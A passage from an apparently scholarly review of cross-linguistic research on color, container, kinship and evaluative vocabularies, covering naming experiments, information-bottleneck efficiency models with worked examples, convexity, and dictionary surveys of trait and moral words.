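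Other parts of Levinson's results fit the older theory. Speakers agreed most on the expression for white, and progressively less on those for black, red, green, yellow and blue, which is the order that Berlin and Kay proposed. The sample was small, included only one woman, and had more schooling than is typical of the island.

The Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, also leave many colors unnamed and often disagree about the rest. But when Lindsey, Brown and colleagues looked at patterns across individual speakers in *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed* (2016), they found the familiar categories in an early form. One person may have a word for a category that a neighbor has no word for, so the community as a whole names more of the universal categories than any one member does.

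### Objections to the chips and the instructions

Several researchers suspect that the chips produced some of the agreement. *Delving Deeper Into Color Space* explains that each colored chip in the standard set is the most saturated one available for its hue and lightness, and that some hues can be much more saturated than others. *Variation of Saturation Across Hue Affects Unique and Typical Hue Choices* (Witzel, 2019) showed that people's choices of the best example of a color shift toward the more saturated hues in the set they are given. Speakers of unrelated languages could therefore have chosen the same red partly because it was especially vivid on the chart they all saw.

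Witzel had already made this objection to the Hadza results. Lindsey and colleagues replied that saturation may help predict which chips people name consistently, but that this doesn't affect their conclusions.

Conway, Ratnasingam and colleagues (2019), in *Communication efficiency of color naming across languages provides a new framework*, add that the survey's instructions were complicated, which may also have affected the choice of best examples. They used simpler instructions with the Tsimane', an Amazonian people with little contact with industrial society, and measured how well a listener could work out which chip a speaker had named. Saturation did not influence this measure, so they applied it to the survey as well. In every language, reds and oranges were easier to communicate than blues and greens. In languages that communicate color more efficiently overall, the extra precision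 appears first for yellow, then brown, then purple.

This account keeps the universal pattern but replaces Berlin and Kay's explanation of it. Conway and colleagues think that people everywhere see colors alike and that communities differ in how useful they find color. The two explanations are hard to separate. In *Color naming reflects both perceptual structure and communicative need* (2018), Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues examined an earlier version of the argument by Conway's group. They sorted the chips into artificial categories only by how similar the colors look, and these categories also favored warm colors. But the real languages showed further signs of communicative need that the artificial categories lacked.

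A community's color vocabulary also depends on its history. *The role of history in how efficient color names evolve* (Moser, 2024) reports work by Colin Twomey, David Brainard and Joshua Plotkin on how vocabularies in the survey could grow. In one example, a language that added words one at a time ended up with six, including one for pink and one for both green and blue. A community with the same needs that invented six words from scratch could instead have separate words for green and blue and none for pink. Both vocabularies would serve their speakers well.

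The survey gives strong evidence that the centers of color categories converge across languages, but the saturation problem makes it uncertain how strongly the best examples converge. Boundaries vary considerably, though within limits, and the number of categories varies most.

### Chains of learners

Comparisons between living languages can't easily show what causes the convergence, because every language has had speakers with the same eyes, similar needs and some contact with neighbors. Xu, Dowman and Griffiths (2013), in *Cultural transmission results in convergence towards colour term universals*, isolated one possible cause in the laboratory. They recruited 390 people in Berkeley, California, and arranged them in 30 chains of 13. The first person in a chain saw examples of colors with made-up names, then used those names to label all 330 of the survey's colors. A random selection of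 each person's answers became the examples for the next person.

Each artificial language had two to six names, and each learner saw only six examples per name. Most chains began with names assigned to colors at random. Learners didn't have to communicate with each other, so any pattern that emerged had to come from how people perceive colors and generalize from examples.

There is a mathematical reason to expect such chains to reveal what learners bring to the task. Suppose that before seeing any examples, a learner gives each possible system of names $h$ a probability $p(h)$. After seeing examples $d$, the learner updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule and picks a system at random in proportion to the result. If the previous person's system was distributed according to $p(h)$, then so is the next person's:

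$$\sum_{d} p(h' \mid d) \sum_{h} p(d \mid h)\,p(h) = \sum_{d} p(h' \mid d)\,p(d) = p(h')$$

The learners' prior expectations are therefore a stable end point, and under fairly general conditions the chain approaches them from any starting point. Real people may not learn this way, but the result explains how a weak preference can determine the outcome when it is applied at every step.

To compare the resulting systems with real languages, Xu and colleagues used a measure called variation of information. For two ways $C$ and $C'$ of dividing the same colors,

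$$VI(C, C') = H(C) + H(C') - 2\,I(C; C')$$

where $H$ is the entropy of each division and $I$ is the information that they share. It is zero if the two systems group the colors identically. The chains that started at random quickly moved toward the survey's languages. From the fourth learner onward, they were no farther from those languages, to within statistical error, than the languages were from each other. This was not just because neighboring colors came to share a name, since the match got worse when Xu and colleagues rotated the systems around the circle of hues.

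The experiment's main weakness is that all the learners spoke English. Nine other English speakers named the same colors using six English words, and their answers were much closer to each other than to the systems from the chains, which rules out that the learners simply relabeled English categories. A lifetime of English may still have influenced which groupings felt natural to them, and Xu and colleagues say that speakers of many other languages would have to repeat the experiment to settle this.

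Still, the chains show that people can arrive at familiar color categories without a common ancestor language, contact between groups or any practical use for the words. This suggests that human perception and learning are enough to produce these categories, but it is not good evidence that a different kind of mind would produce them too. Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023) ran similar chains with small neural networks in *Cultural Evolution via Iterated Learning and Communication Explains Efficient Color Naming Systems*. The resulting systems resembled human ones most clearly when the networks also had to communicate with each other. But even these networks received each color as coordinates in a space designed to match human vision.

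### Sixty containers in three languages

Human eyes put much weaker limits on how people might group bottles, jars and cans than on how they might group colors. In *Knowing versus Naming*, Malt, Sloman and colleagues (1999) showed 60 common containers to speakers of American English, Argentinean Spanish and Mandarin Chinese. The participants named each object and sorted the objects into piles by similarity.

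If we count each object under its most frequent name, the English speakers used seven names, the Spanish speakers fifteen and the Chinese speakers five. The English speakers called 19 of the objects jars and 16 bottles. The Chinese speakers called 40 of them *ping*, more than the English jars and bottles combined. The Spanish speakers called 28 of them *frasco* and only three *botella*, the dictionary translation of "bottle", so they used a different name for at least 13 of the 16 objects that the English speakers called bottles.

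The three groups largely agreed in how they sorted the objects. For each pair of objects, one can count how many people in each group put both in the same pile and how many gave both the same name. Across all the pairs, the pile counts matched closely between languages, but the name counts matched much less well.

The three groups saw much the same similarities among the objects, so most of the difference in naming must have come from something other than perceived similarity. If a name simply labeled a cluster of similar objects, the groups would have named the objects in much the same way, except that some languages might have made finer divisions than others. History is one likely source of the difference, since a community may extend an old name to one new product after another until the name no longer matches a cluster of similar objects. The sorting studies of spatial relations that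 Carstensen describes had a similar outcome.

The agreement in sorting may not be due to human nature, because all three groups lived with mass-produced packaging. Three languages are too few to show how much container names vary worldwide. The color researchers used different measures, so we can't tell exactly how much more conventional container names are than color names.

If thick evaluative words work like container names, two communities could agree about which acts are similar and still disagree about which ones are cruel.

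### Why there are no chips for conduct

Researchers can specify a color chip by its hue, lightness and saturation without using any language's color words. The container set was less neutral because Malt and colleagues chose objects that English speakers would probably call bottles or jars, along with others that resembled them. Their results show that the languages divide this particular set differently, but researchers who had started from the Spanish word *frasco* might have chosen a different 60 objects.

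Critics of the color research such as John Lucy, whose arguments Levinson summarizes, worry that stimuli suited to a researcher's own language will make other languages look more like that language than they are. For example, the Yélî Dnye word *kuu* helps pick out green in the phrase for fresh leaves, so it looks like part of a color term in a color experiment. But speakers also use *kuu* for unripe fruit, raw food and innocent people, and no set of color chips could reveal those uses.

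Researchers have no agreed set of stimuli for conduct. To make one, they would have to decide which features of an act to vary. Harm is an obvious candidate, but a community may care just as much about the rank of the people involved, how they are related or whether one of them has taken a vow. Many of these features are invisible. A film of someone picking fruit doesn't show who owns the tree, and a narrator who supplied the missing facts would have to choose between words like "took" and "stole". Viewers in one community might also see a punishment where viewers in another see an assault, and then a difference in naming wouldn't show that their words differ in meaning.

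There is also no accepted measure of distance between acts. Kay and Regier could estimate how much agreement to expect by chance because they could rotate a language's color categories while keeping their spacing. No one knows how to do the same to a moral vocabulary, so if ten languages agreed on the central cases of "cruel", researchers would struggle to estimate how likely that was by chance.

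The container study's method might be easier to borrow because it needs only a shared set of items. Researchers could collect incidents from members of several communities, pool them, and ask everyone to sort and name them. But people can judge the shape of a jar without approving or disapproving of it, whereas people sorting acts by similarity may group two together just because both seem wrong. The sorting would then no longer be independent of the evaluation that researchers wanted to compare it with.

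## Computational comparison of real and possible vocabularies

Naming experiments show which vocabularies communities have. Researchers can also use a computer to generate vocabularies that no community has, and compare them with the real ones. The leading explanation of how they differ is that real vocabularies are efficient, meaning that speakers can convey nearly as much with them as with any vocabulary of the same complexity. Researchers have tested this for color, household containers and kinship, and the real vocabularies are usually more efficient than the artificial ones. But a domain can have many efficient vocabularies, so languages could all be efficient and still divide the same domain into different categories.

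### Speakers, listeners and the frontier

In the standard model, a speaker has something in mind and says one word, and a listener tries to work out what the speaker meant. Someone who hears "green" knows roughly which color the speaker is thinking of, but not the exact shade. A vocabulary's informativeness is how well listeners can work out what speakers mean, on average. This average depends on how often speakers have to talk about each thing (the need distribution), so being vague about a shade that nobody mentions doesn't make a vocabulary less informative.

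A language with only one color word would be as simple as possible but would give the listener no information about which color was meant, while one with a word for every shade would be very informative but hard to learn. Between these extremes, each level of complexity has a maximum possible informativeness. These maxima form a curve called the frontier, and the efficient-communication account predicts that real vocabularies lie close to it.

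Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, put this into mathematical form. They used the information bottleneck, a method that Naftali Tishby and others had published in 1999. The model has these parts:

- $U$ is the item in the world, such as a color chip.
- $M$ is the speaker's meaning. Because people can't perceive or remember a color exactly, a meaning $m$ is a probability distribution over items, with most of the weight on one chip and some on similar chips.
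- $p(m)$ is the need distribution, the probability that a speaker has to express the meaning $m$.
- $W$ is the word, and $q(w \mid m)$ is the proportion of the time that speakers use the word $w$ for the meaning $m$. In this model, a vocabulary is simply the full table of these proportions.

The best vocabularies minimize

$$F_\beta = I(M;W) - \beta\, I(W;U)$$

The first term is complexity, the information that words carry about the speaker's meanings:

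$$I(M;W) = \sum_{m,w} p(m)\,q(w \mid m)\,\log_2 \frac{q(w \mid m)}{q(w)}$$

where $q(w)$ is how often speakers use the word overall. Complexity is zero if one word covers everything, and highest if every meaning has its own word. The second term contains informativeness, the information that words carry about the items themselves:

$$I(W;U) = \sum_{w} q(w) \sum_{u} \hat m_w(u)\,\log_2 \frac{\hat m_w(u)}{p(u)}$$

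Here $p(u)$ is how likely the listener thinks item $u$ is before hearing a word, and $\hat m_w(u)$ is how likely they think it is after hearing $w$. The model assumes an ideal listener, who averages all the meanings that speakers express with $w$, weighting each meaning by the share of uses of $w$ that express it.

The number $\beta$ is how many bits of complexity one bit of information is worth. If $\beta$ is 1 or less, no vocabulary does better than one with a single word for everything. As $\beta$ rises, the best vocabulary gains more and finer categories. The best vocabularies for all values of $\beta$ make up the frontier.

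To measure how far a real vocabulary is from the frontier, researchers choose the $\beta$ that suits it best and calculate

$$\varepsilon = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(F_\beta - F^*_\beta\right)$$

where $F^*_\beta$ is the lowest value that any vocabulary can reach. An inefficiency $\varepsilon$ of 0.2 means, roughly, that the words convey 0.2 bits less than the best vocabulary of the same complexity.

### An example with four items

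Suppose four items stand in a row, speakers mention each equally often, and people tend to confuse each item with its neighbors. The four meanings are (0.75, 0.25, 0, 0), (0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0), (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25) and (0, 0, 0.25, 0.75). Before hearing a word, the listener thinks all four items are equally likely, which is 2 bits of uncertainty.

One possible language has a word for items 1 and 2 and another for items 3 and 4. Speakers use each word half the time, so the complexity is 1 bit. A listener who hears the first word averages the first two meanings and gets (0.5, 0.375, 0.125, 0), which leaves 1.41 bits of uncertainty. The second word leaves the same amount, so these words convey about 0.59 bits.

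Another language has one word for items 1 and 3 and one for items 2 and 4. Its complexity is also 1 bit. But the first word leaves the listener with probabilities of (0.375, 0.25, 0.25, 0.125), which is 1.91 bits of uncertainty, so these words convey only about 0.09 bits. A vocabulary that groups neighbors is far more informative than one that groups alternate items, although both have two words and the same complexity.

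With four separate words, the complexity is 2 bits, but the words convey only 0.84 bits because the speaker's own meaning is blurred. Of the three options (one word for everything, two words that each cover a pair of neighbors, and four separate words), the two words are best for any $\beta$ between about 1.7 and 4.

The difference between the two-word languages depends entirely on the blur. If speakers always know which item they mean, the meanings become (1, 0, 0, 0) and so on, and both languages convey 1 bit. In *On the Optimality of Kinship Naming*, Le, Lindeman and Alhama prove that without blur, and with an ideal listener, the information that words convey always equals their complexity, so every vocabulary lies exactly on the frontier. Researchers can therefore use the information bottleneck to rank one vocabulary above another of equal complexity only if they specify in advance which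 items are similar.

The result also depends on need. If the blur stays the same but speakers only ever mention items 1 and 2, the words for neighbors convey nothing, because speakers always use the same one. The alternating words, which looked badly designed, are now the only useful ones, because they convey 0.25 bits.

### Color

In an early test, Regier, Kay and Khetarpal (2007) used a simpler measure, scoring color vocabularies on how well they group similar colors and separate dissimilar ones, as *A reinforcement-learning approach to efficient communication* describes. They also compared each color vocabulary in the World Color Survey with rotated versions of itself, like those in Kay and Regier's clustering test. Rotation changes the score because the space of colors that people perceive is irregular, so the same arrangement of categories fits better in some positions than others.

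*On convexity and efficiency in semantic systems* (Imel and Zaslavsky, 2026) repeated the rotation test with the information bottleneck. The chart has 40 columns of hues, so each language has 39 rotated versions. The real vocabulary was more efficient than all 39 in 93 percent of languages. The comparison is demanding because the rotated vocabularies still group neighboring colors.

The 2007 measure worked less well for large vocabularies. Regier, Kay and Khetarpal considered only vocabularies of up to six categories. *Does optimal partitioning of color space account for universal color categorization?* extended their criterion to eleven categories, the number used in English and most industrialized societies, and found the results unsatisfactory. Results for seven to ten categories were mixed. Something besides similarity probably starts to matter as vocabularies grow.

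Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues tested the full account on the survey's 110 languages and American English. They represented the meaning of each chip as a bell-shaped distribution over similar colors, and based its width on how different two colors must be for people to tell them apart comfortably. To guard against overfitting, they estimated the need distribution from four fifths of the languages and tested it on the rest. On average, the vocabularies fell short of the frontier by 0.18 bits. The shortfall was 0.70 bits when the researchers instead measured complexity by the number of common color words. The ideal vocabularies also divided the colors in much the same places as the real ones.

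*Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution* (Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, 2018) reports that a single number, $\beta$, accounts for much of the difference between languages' color vocabularies. Small changes in $\beta$ turn the ideal vocabulary for one language into nearly the ideal one for another. New categories appear at particular values of $\beta$, in roughly the order Berlin and Kay proposed. On this account, a vocabulary with three color words and one with six can lie at different points on the same curve of ideal vocabularies, without either being wrong about color.

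Like the experiments with chains of learners, these tests depend on human vision, because the distances between colors come from a model of what people can see.

### Containers and chains of names

Names for bottles and jars vary more than color names do, and similarity between containers is harder to measure. *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (Zaslavsky, Regier and colleagues, 2019) used data on 192 images of household containers. Thirty-two Dutch speakers and 30 French speakers had named the containers, and another 65 Dutch speakers had sorted them into piles. The researchers treated two containers as similar if many people had put them in the same pile.

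The inefficiency was 0.16 for Dutch and 0.18 for French. The researchers also made 10,000 artificial vocabularies for each language by shuffling which containers its names applied to. These had average inefficiencies of 0.29 and 0.31, and all were less efficient than the real vocabulary. But this test is much easier to pass than the color rotation test. Shuffling spreads each name over unrelated containers, like the alternating words in the four-item example, so most vocabularies that keep similar containers together would probably pass.

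The study also can't explain much of the difference between the two languages. The ideal vocabularies for Dutch and French were nearly identical, since both came from the same similarity data and needs. Both, for example, separated the bottles that French speakers call *bouteille* from those they call *flacon*, but Dutch names don't divide them that way. Zaslavsky and colleagues acknowledge that two closely related languages are too few to show how widely the result holds.

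Thirty people who spoke both Dutch and French named the containers in each language. Their categories in the two languages were more alike than those of monolingual speakers, and about as efficient. Neighboring languages may therefore come to share categories partly through bilingual speakers, which is part of Galton's problem. Finding that a vocabulary is efficient doesn't solve this problem, because a community could have borrowed it instead of developing it independently.

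In *Semantic chaining and efficient communication*, Xu, Regier and Malt (2015) point out that the history of container names seems to conflict with efficiency. Efficient categories should contain things that are all alike, but as a name spreads from one product to the next, the first and last products may have little in common.

*Historical semantic chaining and efficient communication* (2016) looked for chaining in the names that speakers of English, Spanish and Chinese gave to 60 containers in an earlier study by Malt and colleagues. The researchers estimated when each container became common by searching American English texts from 1800 to 2000 for phrases such as "peanut jar". They found evidence of chaining, but the names in all three languages were still efficient compared with a large set of artificial alternatives. Historical texts in Spanish and Chinese were scarcer, so the researchers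 used the English dates for all three languages, which makes the dates for Spanish and Chinese uncertain.

Chaining and efficiency can coexist if people mostly extend names to closely similar things, but the range of meanings a word ends up with may still be hard to predict. English speakers use "dirty" for muddy hands, obscene jokes and fouls in football. Each extension makes some sense, but someone who knew only the first use could hardly guess the last. If thick evaluative words often grow this way, a community's history would affect their boundaries even in an efficient vocabulary.

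### Kinship

In 1860 the anthropologist Lewis Henry Morgan heard an Iowa man on a reservation in Nebraska call a small boy "uncle". In some kinship systems, the word for a mother's brother also covers that brother's sons, who may be much younger than the speaker. Levinson (2012), in *Kinship and Human Thought*, uses this story to show how much kin terms vary, but adds that the world's systems fall into about half a dozen major types.

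Kemp and Regier (2012), in *Kinship categories across languages reflect general communicative principles*, asked why there are so few types of kinship system. They examined how 487 systems group 56 relatives, out of about $10^{55}$ possible groupings. The real systems fall in a tiny part of this range, where words are both simple to define and informative.

Kemp and Regier measured complexity differently from the color researchers. They counted the rules in the shortest set they could find that defines all of a system's kin terms using basic ideas such as "parent", "older" and "female". A word for all one's female ancestors needs few rules, while a single word for one's father, younger sister and second-oldest niece would need many. They measured informativeness by how well a term picks out the intended relative, giving more weight to relatives that people mention more often in texts.

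Speakers rarely confuse one relative with another, but this method can still distinguish between vocabularies because it uses basic ideas in place of the blur used for colors. It also resembles Lewis's suggestion that a class is less natural the longer the definition linking it to fundamental properties. But Lewis started from properties such as mass and charge, whereas Kemp and Regier started from ideas that people already use to think about families. How simple a category looks can depend on which list of basic ideas is used.

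Relatives are also unusually easy to define. In the Science News article *Family labels framed similarly across cultures*, the anthropologist Doug Jones pointed out that a single feature such as sex separates a brother from a sister, but no such feature clearly separates a deer from an elk. Probably no single feature clearly separates cruel acts from similar acts either.

Levinson points out that Galton's problem applies here too. Many of the 487 systems may have developed from one another long ago, and some changes to kinship systems may be hard to reverse. He also notes that Kemp and Regier's account puts limits on kin categories without explaining where the categories come from.

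### Kin terms and obligations

Kinship is the closest of the three domains to values. A kin term identifies a relative and often carries norms about how to treat that relative. In many societies, people are forbidden to marry the cousins they call "brother" or "sister" but are allowed to marry other cousins. Inheritance can also follow kin categories. Levinson describes kinship as crucial for passing on mores and property as well as genes.

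Efficiency scores measure how well a term identifies a person, but they don't measure what the speaker owes that person. The kinship systems that anthropologists call Crow and Omaha are mirror images of each other, and both occur around the world. Crow systems tend to occur where people belong to their mother's clan, and Omaha systems where they belong to their father's. If both are close to the frontier, we can infer little from that about whether a person's main duties lie with the mother's relatives or the father's.

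Duties may still explain some of the categories. A community that forbids marriage within a clan has a practical reason to distinguish relatives inside the clan from those outside it, and its members may talk about that difference often. In the model, the rule would affect the vocabulary through the need distribution. Two communities with different rules could have different kin terms that are both efficient, because the rules lead their members to talk about different things.

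### Whose needs

Most efficiency studies assume the same need distribution for all the languages they compare. Le and colleagues object that communities differ in which relatives they talk about. They estimated need separately for English, Dutch, Spanish and Vietnamese by searching texts for phrases such as "my mother" and counting references to each of 32 relatives.

English, Dutch and Spanish had similar results. Vietnamese words left listeners with more uncertainty, even though Vietnamese makes distinctions that English lacks, such as whether an aunt is older or younger than one's parent. The number of distinctions in a vocabulary is therefore not a reliable measure of how informative it is in use.

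All four languages lay exactly on the frontier, but this isn't evidence that their kin terms are well designed. Le and colleagues assumed no blur and an ideal listener, and by their theorem any vocabulary lies on the frontier under those assumptions, even one that groups relatives at random. In their simulations, languages moved off the frontier when listeners made mistakes.

Their need estimates are also circular, because they depend in part on the vocabulary that the researchers want to explain. When one word covers two kinds of relative, the researchers split its count equally between them. English speakers say "my brother" for both older and younger brothers, so the method assigns equal need to each.

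The color studies have a similar problem. Researchers infer needs from the naming data. For each language, they find the need distribution under which its words would convey the most information, and then they average these distributions. Vocabularies will look better if researchers judge them by needs inferred from vocabularies. Testing on languages left out of the estimate reduces this problem somewhat. In the container study, assuming that speakers mention every container equally often gave similar results, with a slightly worse fit.

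Better evidence comes from a need distribution that doesn't depend on words. Earlier researchers had measured how often each color belongs to a foreground object in a photograph, assuming that people talk more about objects than backgrounds. If needs match a vocabulary perfectly, listeners should be least uncertain about the colors that speakers mention most, and the exact relationship can be calculated. Zaslavsky and colleagues found that the photograph data fit this relationship fairly well, with a correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.32 for needs inferred from artificial categories based only on how similar colors look.

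This supports a role for need in color naming, but it assumes that people everywhere have the same needs. Needs can differ, however. Languages in warm climates are more likely to use one word for both snow and ice, presumably because their speakers have less reason to tell them apart. The need to talk about particular kinds of conduct is likely to vary at least as much, since herders have more occasion to discuss cattle theft than office workers do.

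### Does convexity explain the same facts?

The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors argues that natural categories are convex. If convexity were enough to explain the structure of color vocabularies, researchers could leave needs and trade-offs out of the explanation. Gärdenfors has also suggested that convexity helps make communication efficient.

Imel and Zaslavsky show that convexity and efficiency do not guarantee each other. Suppose someone giving a friend directions uses "straight" for forward or backward and "turn" for left or right. The directions for "straight" lie on opposite sides of a circle, with the directions for "turn" between them, so neither category is convex. These two words can still be the most efficient choice if the friend only needs to know whether to turn. Conversely, any convex vocabulary becomes useless if a single word covers everything people need to mention, as in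 the four-item example.

Color vocabularies can also be convex but inefficient. Imel and Zaslavsky generated 971,525 perfectly convex vocabularies by searching for words that convey little information to the listener. Many were far from the frontier and looked nothing like any human system. In their rotation test, 93 percent of real vocabularies were more efficient than all their rotated versions, but only 13 percent were more convex. Adding convexity barely improved a statistical model that already used efficiency to distinguish real vocabularies from rotated ones.

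In *When Efficient Communication Explains Convexity*, Ranjan and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026) give convexity a larger role. In their color data, more efficient vocabularies tended to be more convex, although the correlation was only 0.298. Real languages were also slightly more convex than artificial ones, even after controlling for efficiency, complexity and informativeness.

They avoided rotation because moving categories around the color chart also changes the distances between the colors in each category, which can distort measures of convexity. This possible distortion is a reason for caution about the 13 percent figure. It matters less for the comparison of efficiency, because that test relies on the irregular distances between colors.

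Ranjan and Steinert-Threlkeld then built small artificial worlds to find out when efficiency leads to convexity. Most of these worlds had items along a line, and the researchers varied how often speakers needed each meaning. When speakers needed all meanings equally often, efficient vocabularies were nearly always convex, and the correlation between efficiency and convexity ranged from 0.78 to 0.96. When speakers mostly needed the meanings at the two ends of the line, the correlation fell to about 0.29. When the two ends also had the same meaning, it fell to about −0.95, because an efficient vocabulary used one word for both ends and another for the middle.

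Value words may often be in this last situation. "Unfair" can apply to shares that are far too small or far too large, with fair shares in between. "Unjust" can cover punishments that are too lenient or too harsh. These categories aren't convex on scales of size and severity, but they are useful if people mainly want to know whether a share or a punishment is acceptable. A different scale, such as distance from the fair share, could restore convexity, but it would already contain the evaluation. Ranjan and Steinert-Threlkeld's results suggest that researchers shouldn't assume value categories are convex before they know what people need to say about conduct.

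### Many vocabularies are efficient

An efficient vocabulary need not resemble a human one. Carlsson and colleagues generated 800 artificial color vocabularies with three to ten categories by choosing category centers at random and assigning nearby colors to each. On the whole, these were more efficient than the languages in the World Color Survey, but 38 percent didn't closely resemble any of the survey's languages.

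Efficiency alone also makes one wrong prediction, because the most efficient vocabulary possible with three color words doesn't match any three-word language in the survey. When the neural networks in Carlsson and colleagues' chains both learned from each other and communicated, most of their three-word vocabularies were close to the human ones, and a smaller group resembled the most efficient one. The human vocabularies may be easier to reach by gradual change.

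Their other simulations suggest how learning and communication combine to shape vocabularies. Networks that only learned from each other ended up with vocabularies that were too simple, and about 6 percent of the time they used the same word for every color. Networks that only communicated developed vocabularies more complex than any in the survey. Networks that did both developed vocabularies about as complex as human ones. The researchers also started some chains with efficient vocabularies unlike any in the survey, and these usually became more like human ones over the generations while staying just as efficient.

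A color vocabulary can be efficient without human biology. In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks to play a game in which one told another which color it had been shown. The networks' vocabularies balanced complexity and informativeness in much the same way as human languages. This result depended on requiring the networks to use separate words instead of continuous signals. Their categories differed somewhat from human ones, so a machine's vocabulary can be as efficient as ours without dividing colors the same way.

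These results explain why languages differ within limits. Complexity and informativeness rule out most possible vocabularies by a wide margin, and history and local needs influence which of the remaining ones a community uses. Most domains probably have no single correct division into categories, which fits Maxwell's useful abstraction hypothesis better than the unique one. But the useful version requires that there be few good candidates. The color results suggest that there can be very many efficient candidates even in a domain with only three dimensions, so a learner would still need human examples to choose among them.

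### What a test on value words would need

Researchers have extended the account to modal words such as *must* and *may*, for which linguists can list the possible meanings in advance. No such list exists for words such as *cruel* and *wrong*, and researchers would first have to measure how similar different acts are.

The result could depend on how similarity is measured. Suppose the four items in the example are acts, arranged by how much harm they do, and a community has one word for acts 1 and 3 and another for acts 2 and 4. If similarity is measured by harm, this vocabulary is nearly useless. But perhaps acts 1 and 3 both break a promise and the other two don't. If members of the community judge similarity by promises, acts 1 and 3 are similar and the same vocabulary is efficient. A low score might therefore mean only that the researchers measured the wrong kind of similarity.

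Asking people to sort acts into piles could produce the opposite error. If they sort partly by whether acts seem wrong, a word for "wrong" will look efficient almost automatically. Researchers could reduce this risk by asking about narrower similarities, such as who was hurt, who gained and what each person knew. They would still have to decide how much weight to give each one, and communities might disagree about that.

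Researchers would have to estimate the need distribution separately for each community. Books and news reports overrepresent murder and fraud, while much everyday moral talk is about rudeness, laziness and broken promises. Recordings of ordinary conversation would be a better source, though people may avoid mentioning some of the acts they condemn most strongly. Researchers would also have to count what people talk about without relying on the evaluative words, or they would repeat the circularity in the kinship estimates.

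With both measurements from several unrelated communities, researchers could test whether one similarity space fits all of them. If one did, and differences in need and complexity explained most of the variation in value words, then value vocabularies would differ as color vocabularies do, by dividing the same space in different ways. If each community's words were efficient only in its own space, the communities would differ in which acts they see as alike, and a translator could not remove that difference by finding better words.

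## Dictionary and text surveys of evaluative words

Dictionaries help researchers find which evaluative meanings have a word in every language, and large collections of text help them measure how closely the words that translate each other match in use. Both tasks are simpler than scoring words like "cruel" the way researchers score color terms, which they can't yet do. Almost every language researchers have checked has words for "good" and "bad", while words for particular virtues and vices appear less consistently. There is much less evidence on how closely any of these words match, and neither kind of source shows which acts speakers apply them to.

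### Twelve dictionaries

Saucier, Thalmayer and Bel-Bahar (2014), in *Human Attribute Concepts*, searched 12 languages for words that describe people. Each language comes from a different family, and the speakers had little chance to influence each other, so the sample deals with Galton's problem about as well as a sample of 12 can. Four of the languages are African (Maa, Supyire, Khoekhoe and Afar), and the rest are Mara Chin, Hmong, Wik-Mungkan, Enga, Fijian, Inuktitut, Hopi and Kuna. The researchers also chose societies whose customs, taken together, roughly matched the mix that ethnographers have recorded in traditional societies worldwide.

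Each dictionary lists the words of the local language and explains them in English. A compiler who instead starts from a list of English words and asks for equivalents tends to record what English speakers care about. Two of the researchers read every entry and marked any term that could describe a person, which gave them 16,857 terms. They then looked for English words that occurred in the definitions for all 12 languages, counting related forms such as "fool", "foolish" and "foolishness" as one word.

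Twenty-eight words occurred in all 12 languages. Many describe bodies, ages and feelings, such as big, old, sick and afraid. Six clearly evaluate people: good, bad, beautiful, useless, stupid and disobedient. Another 41 occurred in 11 of the 12. The table shows how widespread some of the moral words were.

| Languages with the word (of 12) | English words |
|---|---|
| 12 | good, bad, disobedient |
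| 11 | evil, humble, right, wrong |
| 10 | kind, brave, trustworthy |
| 9 | generous, just, greedy |
| 8 | honest, selfish |
| 6 | cruel |
| 2 | loyal |

Thin words are near the top of the table and most thick ones are lower down. Some of the gaps are probably omissions by the dictionaries' compilers. The Kuna dictionary lacked "wrong" and 19 other words that all 11 of the other dictionaries had. Only 5 percent of its entries describe people, compared with at least 9 percent in each of the others, so its compiler may have left many such words out.

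Other entries may overstate the agreement. Saucier and colleagues could not always tell whether the words translated as "right" and "wrong" apply to people, and "right" can also mean "correct". They also note that a "good" person may be virtuous or merely competent. A language could therefore count as having words for "right" and "good" just because its speakers can talk about a right answer and a good hunter. The survey is strong evidence that general words of praise and criticism are widespread, but weaker evidence that every language has a word for moral rightness.

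Twelve languages are also too few to establish that a word is universal. If a share $p$ of the world's languages lacked a word for "good", the probability that 12 languages chosen at random would all have one is $(1-p)^{12}$. Even if one language in five lacked the word, all 12 would have it about 7 percent of the time. Saucier and colleagues accept that a concept might not count as universal if at least 5 percent of languages lacked a word for it. To be 95 percent confident that the share is lower than that, researchers would need 59 independent languages, all with the word, and a single dictionary that omitted it by mistake would create a false exception.

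Saucier and colleagues suggest that these words are so common because every society has standards of conduct, so its members need words for people who meet them or fall short. Where some people have authority over others, people can also be disobedient. They add that a division between good and bad fits what psychologists know about how brains respond to things worth approaching or avoiding. Both explanations could be true, and neither implies that communities agree about what is good. Horgan and Timmons's view of translation would also predict this result.

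### The trouble with English definitions

Because the survey counts English words, it can make broad concepts look more universal than narrow ones. Suppose two languages each have a word for a man who hides meat from his relatives. One lexicographer defines it as "bad, stingy" and the other as "bad, miserly". The survey would find a match on "bad" but none on the narrower idea, although the two words mean the same thing.

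Saucier and colleagues tested part of this objection. Other psychologists had already measured the breadth of 168 of the English words, roughly the range of behavior each one covers. Breadth had almost no correlation with the number of languages that had the word (less than 0.07). "Jealous" and "greedy", for instance, are narrow but widespread. But the test doesn't rule out a bias toward common words, since a lexicographer may prefer a word like "jealous" because it is common, not because it is broad. Synonyms clearly made some difference, since "brave" and "bold" were each missing from two languages but every language had at least one of them.

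Wood, Gurven and Goldberg (2020), in *Ubiquitous Personality-Trait Concepts in 13 Diverse and Isolated Languages*, therefore matched groups of synonyms instead of single words. They used 100 groups that Goldberg had earlier formed from 339 English adjectives. One group contains "brave", "courageous" and "daring". To the definitions that Saucier's team had collected, they added a second dictionary each for Kuna and Enga, and a thirteenth language, Tsimane, from lowland Bolivia. Wood then read each definition and decided which group, if any, it matched in meaning.

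Two raters agreed that nine of the 100 concepts were present in all 13 languages: cheerfulness, lethargy, rudeness, stinginess, deceit, laziness, fear, intelligence and stupidity. Several of these are faults people blame each other for, so some thick concepts seem to be about as widespread as thin ones when synonyms are counted. "Good" and "bad" are missing from the list only because Goldberg's groups don't include such general words.

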